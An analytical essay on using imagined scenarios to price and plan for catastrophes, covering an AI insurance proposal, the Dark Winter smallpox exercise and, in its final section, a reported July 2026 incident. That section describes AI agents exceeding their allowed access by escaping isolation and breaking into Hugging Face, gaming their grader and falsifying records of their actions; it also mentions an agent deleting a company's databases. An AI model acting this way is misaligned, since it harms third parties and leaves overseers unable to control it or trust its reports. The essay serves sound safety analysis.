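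The Treasury didn't ask insurers how likely the Atlanta attack was. Insurers also need that probability to set a premium, and it is much harder to estimate.

### Writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing something similar for AI, but with probabilities. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has studied how the American government regulates medicines. When a new drug damages the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they only need to find out how often the drug causes it. But nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with advanced AI.

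Under the proposal, one group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and commission another account. They can repeat this as long as the next round seems worth its cost.

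Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three sets. They label the last one with a Latin phrase meaning "God alone knows".

| Set | Example | Weight from history alone | Weight in the proposed process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | An AI agent deletes a company's databases | Taken from records | Taken from records |
| Imagined but not observed | A faulty update makes agents at 1,000 companies fail together | None | The underwriters' estimate |
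| Not yet imagined | Nobody can give one | None | None |

Each round of writing turns an unimagined event into an imagined one, and a real catastrophe adds an event to the historical record. An analyst who relies only on history gives no weight to events that have never happened. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. But the proposed process also gives no weight to events that nobody has imagined, however many rounds it runs.

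### What one imagined event adds

The paper borrows a standard model from insurance mathematics. A running total follows a steady trend, varies at random and drops suddenly whenever a catastrophe strikes:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here αt is the trend over t years, σw(t) is the random variation, and each Z is the loss from one of the N catastrophes so far. The process concerns only the sudden drops. If catastrophes of some type happen λ times a year on average, and each costs ξ on average, their expected cost per year is

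λ × ξ

In an example with made-up figures, an insurer covers 1,000 companies that let AI agents handle their orders and payments. In ten years it has paid for 20 separate mistakes at an average cost of 3 million, so from its records it would expect two mistakes a year, costing 6 million in total.

Then someone writes a scenario in which all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and a faulty update makes every agent pay the wrong suppliers. Underwriters think this might happen once in 200 years and would cost 2 million per company, or 2 billion in total.

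| Event | Times per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's agent makes a mistake | 2 | 3 million | 6 million |
| A faulty update hits every company | 0.005 | 2 billion | 10 million |
| Total | | | 16 million |

Including the imagined event more than doubles the expected loss. The insurer's records give no reason to doubt this estimate, because an event that happens once in 200 years has about a 95 percent chance of not happening in any given ten years.

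The average also understates the problem. Five losses of 2 million every year would cost the same 10 million a year, and the insurer could pay for them out of its premiums. The faulty update would cost nothing in almost every year and 2 billion in one weekend. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who ignores imagined events underestimates this year-to-year variation as well as the average.

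### When the estimate beats history

The total of 16 million is what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimator. It adds up rate times average loss for every observed or imagined type of catastrophe. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who never speculates systematically but may still notice some imagined dangers. If π is the chance of noticing one, the analyst's estimate falls short by

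(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If the analyst has a 30 percent chance of noticing the faulty update, their estimate would average 9 million, 7 million too low. The gap is largest in the early rounds, and when ordinary analysts notice little on their own and learn slowly.

But the analyst's estimate comes out too low only because the formula uses 16 million as the correct figure. If the faulty update could never happen, the correct figure would be 6 million, and the more elaborate estimate would be 10 million too high. So the formula shows that speculation raises the estimate, which was already obvious, but not that it makes the estimate more accurate.

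It is fairer to compare both estimates with the true expected loss from the update, which nobody knows. The estimate from past losses alone is zero, and the underwriters' estimate is 10 million. The underwriters are closer if the true figure is above 5 million. In general, including an imagined event reduces the error as long as its estimated loss is less than twice the true one, so even a severe underestimate is better than zero.

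That is a demanding standard for an event that has never happened, since reasonable people could put the faulty update at once in 20 years or once in 2,000. There are two reasons to relax it. An insurer may prefer to err on the high side, because charging too little could bankrupt it, while charging too much would only lose it customers. And if underwriters rate dozens of different events, some of their mistakes will cancel out. The paper relies on this when it assumes that mistakes about the size of losses average out to zero. If underwriters were all too pessimistic in the same way, the total would get worse with every round.

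### Nothing forgotten

The model assumes that nobody forgets an event once somebody has observed or imagined it. The history of nuclear safety is a good reason to doubt this. Left-wing commandos raided a nuclear power station near Buenos Aires in 1973, and Basque separatists attacked several in Spain later that decade. Yet according to the Treasury, when the American regulator told plant operators in 1988 to assess the risks from outside events such as earthquakes and windstorms, it did not include deliberate attacks. The regulator may have covered sabotage under separate security rules, but the risk assessments still omitted a kind of event that had already happened.

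A written archive would help if someone kept it up to date. For example, once companies start testing updates on a few customers first, the faulty update becomes less likely, and the old estimate of once in 200 years is too high.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could learn from detailed records of the scenarios. They also suggest that a hostile AI might avoid the harms people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. They would therefore keep some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for other insurers and governments to check those scenarios.

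### Judging without data

Underwriters can judge an event without data only if its parts have a record. The best precedent also comes from nuclear power. In 1975, before any serious accident at a large American power station, the Rasmussen Report estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown. Engineers calculated the failure rate of a whole reactor from the failure rates they had observed in pumps and valves. They concluded that accidents were more likely than people had believed but would do less harm to the public. After the accident at Three Mile Island four years later, the regulator began to use the method more widely.

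Parts of the faulty update scenario can be estimated from experience, because software companies know how often they withdraw an update and how quickly their customers install one. A scenario in which an AI secretly plans to take over a country has almost no parts like that. Terrorism falls in between. Companies have sold computer models of it since 2002, but the Treasury still reports that the small number of attacks makes their frequency and cost hard to model.

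Underwriters would have trouble even with the paper's own sample scenario. It builds on the drug-design software that Urbina and Ekins had reversed. Its terrorist gets into a laboratory and makes a nerve agent in a single step, although that step probably determines whether the attack is possible.

The Atlanta scenario is specific enough to make its loss easy to estimate, but that also makes its probability almost useless. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, and so is the chance on any other corner. An underwriter has to estimate the combined chance of all similar attacks on American cities and use their average loss instead of Atlanta's. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are enough to judge an event's cost and frequency, but leave the question open. The groups of events also must not overlap. If writers produce ten versions of the faulty update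 and the organisers add all ten, the insurer will count the same danger ten times.

### Separating writers from underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues have one group write the stories and another judge them, so that underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically. This is the best idea in the paper. Kokotajlo's team both wrote *AI 2027* and judged how likely it was, and people who have spent months on a story are poorly placed to decide that it is far-fetched.

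But underwriters who never meet the writers still read their narratives. The paper calls for "thick" narratives, rich in causes and consequences, and such detail can make an event seem more probable, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. One remedy is to have one group of underwriters estimate the probability from a short summary and another estimate the loss from the full story.

Repeating the cycle also weakens the separation between writers and underwriters. The paper's introduction describes writing and underwriting as "each informing and refining the other over time", but its mathematics leaves out any interaction between the two groups. Writers who see which stories produced the largest losses may well write more stories like them. Both groups could also read the same newspapers and share the same fears from the start.

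### Complacency and alarm

Carpenter and colleagues claim that their process tempers both complacency and overreaction. The claim about complacency is convincing, because a company that has never thought about a faulty update will take it more seriously after seeing a figure of 10 million a year, even a rough one. Carpenter and colleagues concede that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they still haven't imagined.

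The claim about alarm is weaker, because each new scenario can only add to the total. The process can calm an official who already fears a catastrophe, but only if the underwriters judge it less likely than the official does.

A large enough imagined loss can also make up most of the total expected loss, just as it can seem to justify any precaution. If an imagined AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance per year adds $10 million to the expected annual loss, while a one-in-a-thousand chance adds $10 billion.

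The paper's argument works if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume this without testing it. They also consider the opposite case, in which the underwriters are as anxious as the people writing the stories. One exaggerated estimate could then lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology, a mistake that an analyst who never speculated would have avoided. They warn regulators not to impose the strictest rules just because an exercise has produced a story about the end of the world.

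Professional underwriters are probably more sceptical than most people, partly because their employer loses money when they are wrong. Nobody loses money on a survey estimate, so asking underwriters whether they would sell a policy at the price they have just calculated would better test what they believe.

### Selling less cover

Since late 2025, insurers have mostly been unwilling to cover the largest AI risks. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from standard liability policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Berkley's exclusion is extremely broad and applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", according to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

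In January 2026, the organisation that writes the standard wording for much of American commercial insurance published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt the exclusions, though they may not all apply them. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out that ordinary policies still cover many losses involving AI.

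Most existing cover for AI risk is accidental. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Such policies can lead to disputes after a loss.

By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now promise to cover security failures caused by AI. But a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and some policies exclude a single failure that hits many customers at once. Policies may also not cover damage an AI agent does without an intruder. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used a valid access token to delete the firm's databases in nine seconds.

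Insurers can price ordinary mistakes by an AI model fairly well, because they can run the model through thousands of simulated tasks and count its errors. Large or simultaneous failures are harder to insure. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". An executive at Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by one widely used model.

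That is the same faulty update, which hasn't happened. Insurers imagined it without much help, unlike the analysts in the paper who give unobserved events no weight, and many tried to avoid the risk instead of pricing it. Excluding a risk protects the insurer, but the companies that use the model still face the same danger without cover. In a 2026 letter to leading insurers, reported by the Hindustan Times, the head of the insurance business at Marsh, the world's largest broker, called excluding AI risks a "backward step" and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions.

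Some industry officials want the American government to share the losses, as it has done for terrorism since 2002. If the government considers this, it could start by asking insurers to estimate their losses from a scenario without estimating its probability, which is harder. It could specify a widely used AI model, a date, and how many hours every agent that relies on the model makes wrong payments. Insurers would need to know which of their customers use that model, just as they needed addresses in Atlanta. If they don't know, they can start asking when customers renew their policies.

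## The smallpox exercise of 2001 and the vaccination campaign that followed

A government that acts on an imagined attack can do more harm than an insurer that loses customers by overestimating an imagined loss. The American campaign against smallpox is a useful case because its outcome is known. In June 2001, a group of officials rehearsed a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. Eighteen months later, the government announced that it would vaccinate people against smallpox, which had disappeared more than 20 years before.

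### Thirteen days in December

The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the idea came from John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University designed the exercise with two colleagues from ANSER, a research institute. Twelve current and former officials played the National Security Council and its guests. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played the CIA director, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

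CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) summarises the scenario. Terrorists release the virus in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, infecting 3,000 people. The council hears of the outbreak on 9 December and has 12 million doses of vaccine for the country. The players decide to vaccinate patients' contacts and health and safety workers first. Six days later, there are 2,000 cases in 15 states, and only 1.25 million doses remain. By 22 December, there are 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and no new vaccine will arrive for at least four weeks. Advisers tell the players that in the worst case 3 million people would fall ill and 1 million would die.

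Lakoff points out in *Unprepared* that no decision by the players could have averted the disaster. The designers wanted to convince senior officials that biological weapons were a serious threat and to get them to act. They showed the players invented news reports with pictures of dying patients.

The scenario covered missing defences in detail but included very little about the attackers. Nobody played the enemy, as someone would have in a Cold War exercise, and the players never learned who was responsible or where the virus came from. Yet in *Smallpox*, an earlier written scenario, O'Toole (1999) had judged that only terrorists with the support of a rogue state could obtain and use the virus. An exercise about hospitals can leave out how attackers would get the virus, but a decision to vaccinate people in advance depends on whether anyone hostile has it.

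### How many people does one patient infect?

The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. They had looked at 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and according to Lakoff, they modelled the rate on a Yugoslav outbreak of 1972 because that rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. They said, however, that their assumptions were not definitive predictions.

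This number matters more than any other in the scenario because it multiplies with every round of infection. If 3,000 people start an outbreak and each patient infects R others, the number of new cases in round n is

3,000 × Rⁿ

The table compares the exercise with three published figures. Its rows don't account for any effort to slow the disease, so they are all too high for a real outbreak.

| Basis for the rate | People infected by each patient | New cases, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
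|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 51 Western outbreaks | 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Model by government researchers | 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| Nigerian outbreak of 1967 | 6.9 | 21,000 | 143,000 | 986,000 |
| Dark Winter | 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The advisers' worst case of 3 million cases comes from three rounds of transmission in which each infected person infects ten others. If each person infected three others instead, the third round would be 37 times smaller.

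The median of two comes from *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The rate of three comes from *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001). Meltzer's team, most of whom worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, described even three as well above the historical average. J. Michael Lane, who once ran the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, made the same criticism in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. He said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people and usually felt too ill to leave their beds by the time they were infectious. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate the sick.

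Other estimates are higher. Gani and Leach calculated a rate of 3.5 to 6 from European outbreaks in the nineteenth century, and Eichner and Dietz arrived at the Nigerian figure of 6.9. Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, review both. These estimates describe how the disease would spread if nobody were immune and nobody intervened. Dark Winter's designers assumed that about a fifth of Americans were still immune. If immune people were spread evenly through the population, a patient who infected ten people would have infected

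10 / 0.8 = 12.5

in a population without immunity, which is nearly twice the Nigerian figure.

A rate of ten is defensible for the first round, though. Bhatnagar and colleagues found a median rate of 15 when the disease spread in a hospital and doctors had failed to recognise the first case, and three when they had recognised it. They add that smallpox might spread faster in America today than it did then, because people travel more, fewer are immune and few doctors have seen a case. It is much harder to defend a rate that stays at ten for several rounds after the whole country has heard about the disease. The Yugoslav outbreak stopped at about 175 cases, after the authorities had vaccinated 18 million people.

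A later smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, used lower transmission rates. In this January 2005 exercise about a transatlantic summit, former secretary of state Madeleine Albright played the American president (Los Angeles Times, 2005). Each patient was assumed to infect an average of three others in the first round and only 0.25 in the next, once vaccination and other measures had begun (Center for Health Security, 2022).

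### Did the exercise cause the campaign?

The people who made the decision knew about Dark Winter. Lakoff reports that Vice President Dick Cheney, homeland security chief Tom Ridge and senior members of Congress received briefings on it. Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to the exercise several times, and that the vaccination plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models.

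But in those 18 months, terrorists also killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and in the following weeks somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. The CDC had ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine before any of this. By March 2002, it had 209 million on order, so most of the increase came after the attacks. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), an independent review by the Institute of Medicine, says that the reasons for the campaign can be considered only against the background of the 2001 attacks.

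In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated an even chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's biological weapons programme. When the government announced the vaccination campaign two months later, it was also preparing to invade Iraq. The invasion began in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that Iraq held the virus.

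How much Dark Winter contributed to the vaccination campaign is a matter of judgement, because we can't know what would have happened without it. The attacks and the approaching war would probably have led to some programme against biological weapons anyway. The exercise more plausibly affected which disease the government chose. The real attacker had used anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, yet the civilian campaign was against smallpox. But that choice is weak evidence of the exercise's influence, because specialists in biological defence had agreed as early as 1999 that smallpox was the main danger. One of them, D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication of the disease, said then that an attack was unlikely but would be a catastrophe.

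### Ten million planned, about 40,000 vaccinated

The government planned to vaccinate 10.5 million volunteers in phases, but only about 40,000 civilians came forward, fewer than one in 250. The armed forces could order their members to take the vaccine and reached far more people, 455,000 according to Relias Media's *IOM*.

Early in 2003, doctors reported heart inflammation and heart attacks in people who had just been vaccinated. In March, the CDC advised people with heart disease not to take the vaccine. Investigators later linked the vaccine to the inflammation but could not establish that it had caused the heart attacks. These complications were rare, but most volunteers were healthy and accepted the risk to protect themselves and others against a smallpox release that had not occurred.

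Brian Strom chaired the Institute of Medicine committee that advised the CDC throughout the campaign. In August 2003, he told reporters that smallpox was not the only threat to public health and that vaccination was not the only way to prepare for it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Cautions Against General Public Getting Smallpox Vaccine* (2003). The committee's final report, published by the National Academies, criticises the campaign for lacking an explicit scientific and public health rationale. The report does not call the campaign a failure, but Strom said that it had damaged the credibility of federal health officials and left it unclear how well prepared the country was, as HealthDay (2005) reported.

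The missing rationale could have been a short comparison of the chance of an attack with C/L, the harm the campaign would do divided by the harm it would prevent in an attack. Suppose vaccinating 10.5 million people would kill 20 of them. If vaccinating them before an attack instead of afterward would save 100,000 lives, the campaign is justified when the chance of an attack exceeds 0.02 percent. If it would save only 1,000 lives, the chance has to exceed 2 percent.

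The answer therefore depends heavily on the rate of spread, because a rate of ten makes the imagined loss enormous. It also depends on how well the country could respond once an attack had begun. The vaccine still works up to about four days after infection, so a nurse could wait for the first confirmed case before taking it. Lane proposed instead vaccinating around 40,000 emergency workers in advance, and otherwise only people who came into contact with a patient. This is close to what happened, although the government had intended to vaccinate 260 times as many people.

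Ken Alibek, a former head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who supported a wider campaign, told Scientific American that even a small outbreak would be economically and psychologically devastating. He worked for a company that was developing treatments for biological weapons. Supporters could also cite a man who walked into the lobby of a German hospital by mistake in 1970, left, and still caught smallpox from a patient there. But this happened because the patient had an unusual cough, and an exceptional case is a poor basis for vaccinating millions of people.

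### What the exercise got right

Defenders of Dark Winter say it exposed weaknesses that existed whether or not anyone attacked. Nunn told Congress in July 2001 that the exercise was only a test, but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency." The country had few doses of vaccine and no factory ready to make more. Hospitals had no room for thousands of extra patients. The players also argued about whether the president or the governors should control the National Guard, and Keating warned that governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies".

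The designers already knew about most of these problems and built the scenario around them, so the exercise mostly publicised them rather than discovering them. But the problems were ones that anyone could check, since an official can count the doses in a warehouse and a lawyer can find out who commands the National Guard. This part of Dark Winter does well on the tests of diagnostic use.

The vaccine shortage doesn't depend on the disputed assumption that each patient infects ten others. Meltzer and colleagues examined records of past outbreaks and found that the authorities had vaccinated a median of 2,155 people for each case. At that ratio, 12 million doses would run out after about 5,600 cases. If an attack infected 3,000 people and each of them infected only two others, the first round of transmission would add 6,000 cases.

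The shortage depends on the size of the attack. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that with 100 people infected at the start instead of 3,000, and a transmission rate of three, isolation and vaccination would stop the outbreak at about 4,200 cases. That would take roughly 9 million doses, which the country had. But the number of vaccinations per case in past outbreaks had ranged from nine in a Brazilian town to more than 100,000 in Yugoslavia, so they allowed a wide margin and concluded that a stock of 40 million doses, more than twice what the CDC held, should be adequate.

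Researchers who thought the exercise's transmission rate was far too high still agreed that the country needed more vaccine. Stockpiled vaccine costs money, but it can't cause heart inflammation unless it is given to people, and the government can wait to use it until it is needed. The Institute of Medicine describes the CDC's preparations as having two parts. The first was largely vaccinating emergency workers in advance, and the second was getting people, supplies and facilities ready to respond after an attack. Dark Winter was a good argument for the second part. The first also required some evidence that an enemy had the virus and might use it, which no exercise could provide.

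### Twelve terrorist attacks and one kind of pandemic

The same preoccupation with terrorism affected American planning more widely. In the years after 2001, the federal government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to draw up a list of the capabilities the country needed for any disaster. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues say this choice skewed the list towards terrorism.

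Suppose planners rank capabilities by the share of scenarios that call for them. A laboratory that identifies bomb residue might help in ten of the 12 terrorist attacks and none of the three other disasters, so it would score 67 percent. A system for evacuating people without cars might be indispensable in the hurricane and the earthquake but useless in the rest, so it would score 13 percent. These scores reflect how many scenarios of each kind the planners wrote. Choosing scenarios for variety, as Mengesha's team proposes, would reduce this problem.

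British planners made a different mistake. From 2008 to 2020, the government's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk. This was reasonable, because there had been several influenza pandemics in the previous century and nobody had to imagine a new kind of threat. But the planners prepared for influenza in particular, and their plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread widely, as happened with Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, similarly concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and criticised its 2011 strategy as too inflexible.

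*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, notes that many countries' exercises, like Britain's, had concentrated on influenza, which may have left them less prepared for other viruses. It also allows that some influenza plans may have contained the right guidance for Covid-19, in which case governments that didn't follow them were partly at fault.

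A country that had prepared only for smallpox would have had an even larger blind spot. Smallpox patients pass on less than 3 percent of their infections before they have a fever, according to Nishiura and colleagues, and about 24 percent before the rash appears. If each patient would normally infect six people, isolating everyone before the rash reduces that to

6 × 0.238 ≈ 1.4

Tracing patients' contacts and vaccinating them could then stop the outbreak. If a different disease spread just as fast, but patients passed on half of their infections before they felt ill, isolating everyone at the first symptom would still leave three new cases for each patient, and the outbreak would keep growing quickly. Changing one assumption can therefore defeat a plan that would have worked very well against the disease it was designed for.

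### From probable threats to possible ones

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, applies this kind of criticism to AI. It is about "futurethink", Montgomery and Nelson's term for using fictional scenarios to predict how AI and other new technologies will affect national security.

Montgomery and Nelson accept that ranking threats by probability and impact often fails. People round small probabilities down to zero. Before September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Planners also cannot rank an outcome they have not thought of.

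Many planners have therefore turned to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, in which they consider how bad an event would be without estimating how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson think this can be valuable, and they cite Dark Winter as a good example because its lessons about hospitals and divided authority also applied outside the fictional scenario. But people who stop estimating probabilities still have opinions about them. They fix on the first scenario they hear, find it more likely once they have imagined it, and neglect its probability altogether if it frightens them enough. The paper's most serious example is American policy towards Iraq. Under what the journalist Ron Suskind called the one percent doctrine, officials treated a threat as certain if there was a 1 percent chance that it was real.

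Leaving out the probability also makes assumptions easier to hide. "Terrorists could attack us with smallpox" sounds like a single claim, and it is hard to deny. Anyone estimating its probability would have to ask whether Iraq had the virus, whether it would give the virus to terrorists, whether they could infect thousands of people without being caught, and how far the disease would spread. The estimate might be worthless, but working through the questions would show where evidence was missing.

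Montgomery and Nelson propose two rules for AI scenarios, adapted from research on imagined alternatives to history. A scenario should change as little about the world as possible, so it should not need a sudden technical breakthrough or data that nobody could collect. It should also respect the limits of real organisations. No army has ever adopted a new technology without delays or failed projects, so a scenario should not assume that an enemy will adopt AI that way.

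The second rule is excellent, and it applies to defenders too. The first has held up less well. In 2020, no AI agent could read a company's email and decide by itself how to respond, so a planner who followed the rule strictly would have rejected any scenario about such an agent. Five years later, researchers were testing whether such agents would commit blackmail. In a field that moves this quickly, it seems better to let a scenario include a breakthrough, as long as the author names it and says what evidence would show it was coming.

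### What a vivid adversary crowds out

Montgomery and Nelson worry mainly that a few exotic scenarios take attention away from a larger number of ordinary ones. Their AI example is the "paperclip apocalypse", in which a system with the goal of making paperclips destroys humanity in a struggle for resources. They call it extraordinarily implausible and complain that it crowds out more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. But a power-seizing AI is a strange example of an ordinary danger, since it is also an imagined adversary and fairly dramatic. Mistakes, faulty updates and badly set permissions would be better examples.

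Suppose a company can deal with only one of two threats this year. One is a scheming AI that ruins the company, with a probability of one in 10,000 and a loss of 1 billion. The other is an agent that deletes customers' records by mistake, with a probability of one in ten and a loss of 5 million. The expected losses are 100,000 and 500,000, so the company should deal with accidental deletion first. But a scheming AI makes a better story, and somebody has probably written it already. Few people hold tabletop exercises about an error-prone agent with too many permissions, although one like it deleted PocketOS's databases in nine seconds.

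Preparing for an adversary can make accidents more likely. The psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, whom Montgomery and Nelson cite, found that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planners who expect a surprise attack will keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, which leaves less time to discover that a warning was false. An AI company could unknowingly make a similar tradeoff. If it fears spies and lets only a handful of people see its strongest model, fewer people can notice that the model is malfunctioning.

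A planner can test for this by replacing the adversary with an accident and asking which of the proposed defences would still work. If a traveller had accidentally brought an unknown virus to Oklahoma City, spare hospital beds and clear rules about who commands the National Guard would have helped just as much, but millions of smallpox vaccinations would have achieved nothing. The same test applies to AI agents. Software that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of a plot is useful only if there is a plot, while a rule that a person must approve every deletion also stops accidental deletions.

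Defences that pass this test should usually come first, but they are not always enough, because adversaries, unlike accidents, adapt. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will normally describe the deletion accurately when it asks for approval, but one trying to deceive its operators could describe it as routine maintenance. A company with good evidence that its agents sometimes deceive people would also need someone to compare the agents' requests with their actions.

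## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the scenarios that preceded it

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI falsified some records of their actions while looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

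### A test of hacking skill

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed. It describes this as routine testing. It had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Instead it relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Some came from a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

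On 8 July, some agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them all with software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They reached the internet through the same service, found login details that people had accidentally exposed, and on 11 July began breaking into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of its systems to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded private data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

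The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and if the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5 percent. But METR also looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and took part anyway. A comment on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* highlights one agent that called the activity malicious and refused.

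### What were the agents looking for?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. METR, however, found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way.

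OpenAI hadn't installed that check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for what the agents did as well as what they wrote. If the agents had been seeking only answers, they would probably have stopped once they had them. The written reasoning would be weaker evidence by itself, since models can leave out what influenced them. METR also had to rely on AI systems for much of the reading, and it describes those systems as often unreliable.

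The explanation affects what a company should fix. Hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that could already produce them. The trouble seems to have started with tasks that had no solution. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives

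(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may be extremely difficult instead of impossible. Either way, a tester can count them before giving them to a very persistent agent.

OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour during training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often.

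### Two months of warnings

An agent sent the first known message to other agents on 12 May, 60 days before the attack. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the software service. A security alarm went off the next day, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

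On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators then found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Hindsight makes some of them look clearer than they were. A fair judgment of the 27 June decision would depend on how many similar alarms had come to nothing, and OpenAI doesn't give that number. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is much harder to excuse, because by then the company knew that its agents had taken over an internal service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't appreciate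 the importance of the agents' messages to one another.

OpenAI also took a long time to discover its role. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents breaking into its internal systems. While investigating, staff found login details for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

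It took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify the probable culprit, and luck helped, because the alarm of 19 July was about a separate intrusion. If the agents had stopped after losing access to Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect them to the break-in.

### What three earlier texts anticipated

At least three works from the first half of 2025 described something similar. In January, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies and regulators paid too much attention to testing models just before release. *AI 2027* followed in April, and RAND first ran its Robot Insurgency exercise that spring.

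| Feature of the attack | METR's article | *AI 2027* | Robot Insurgency |
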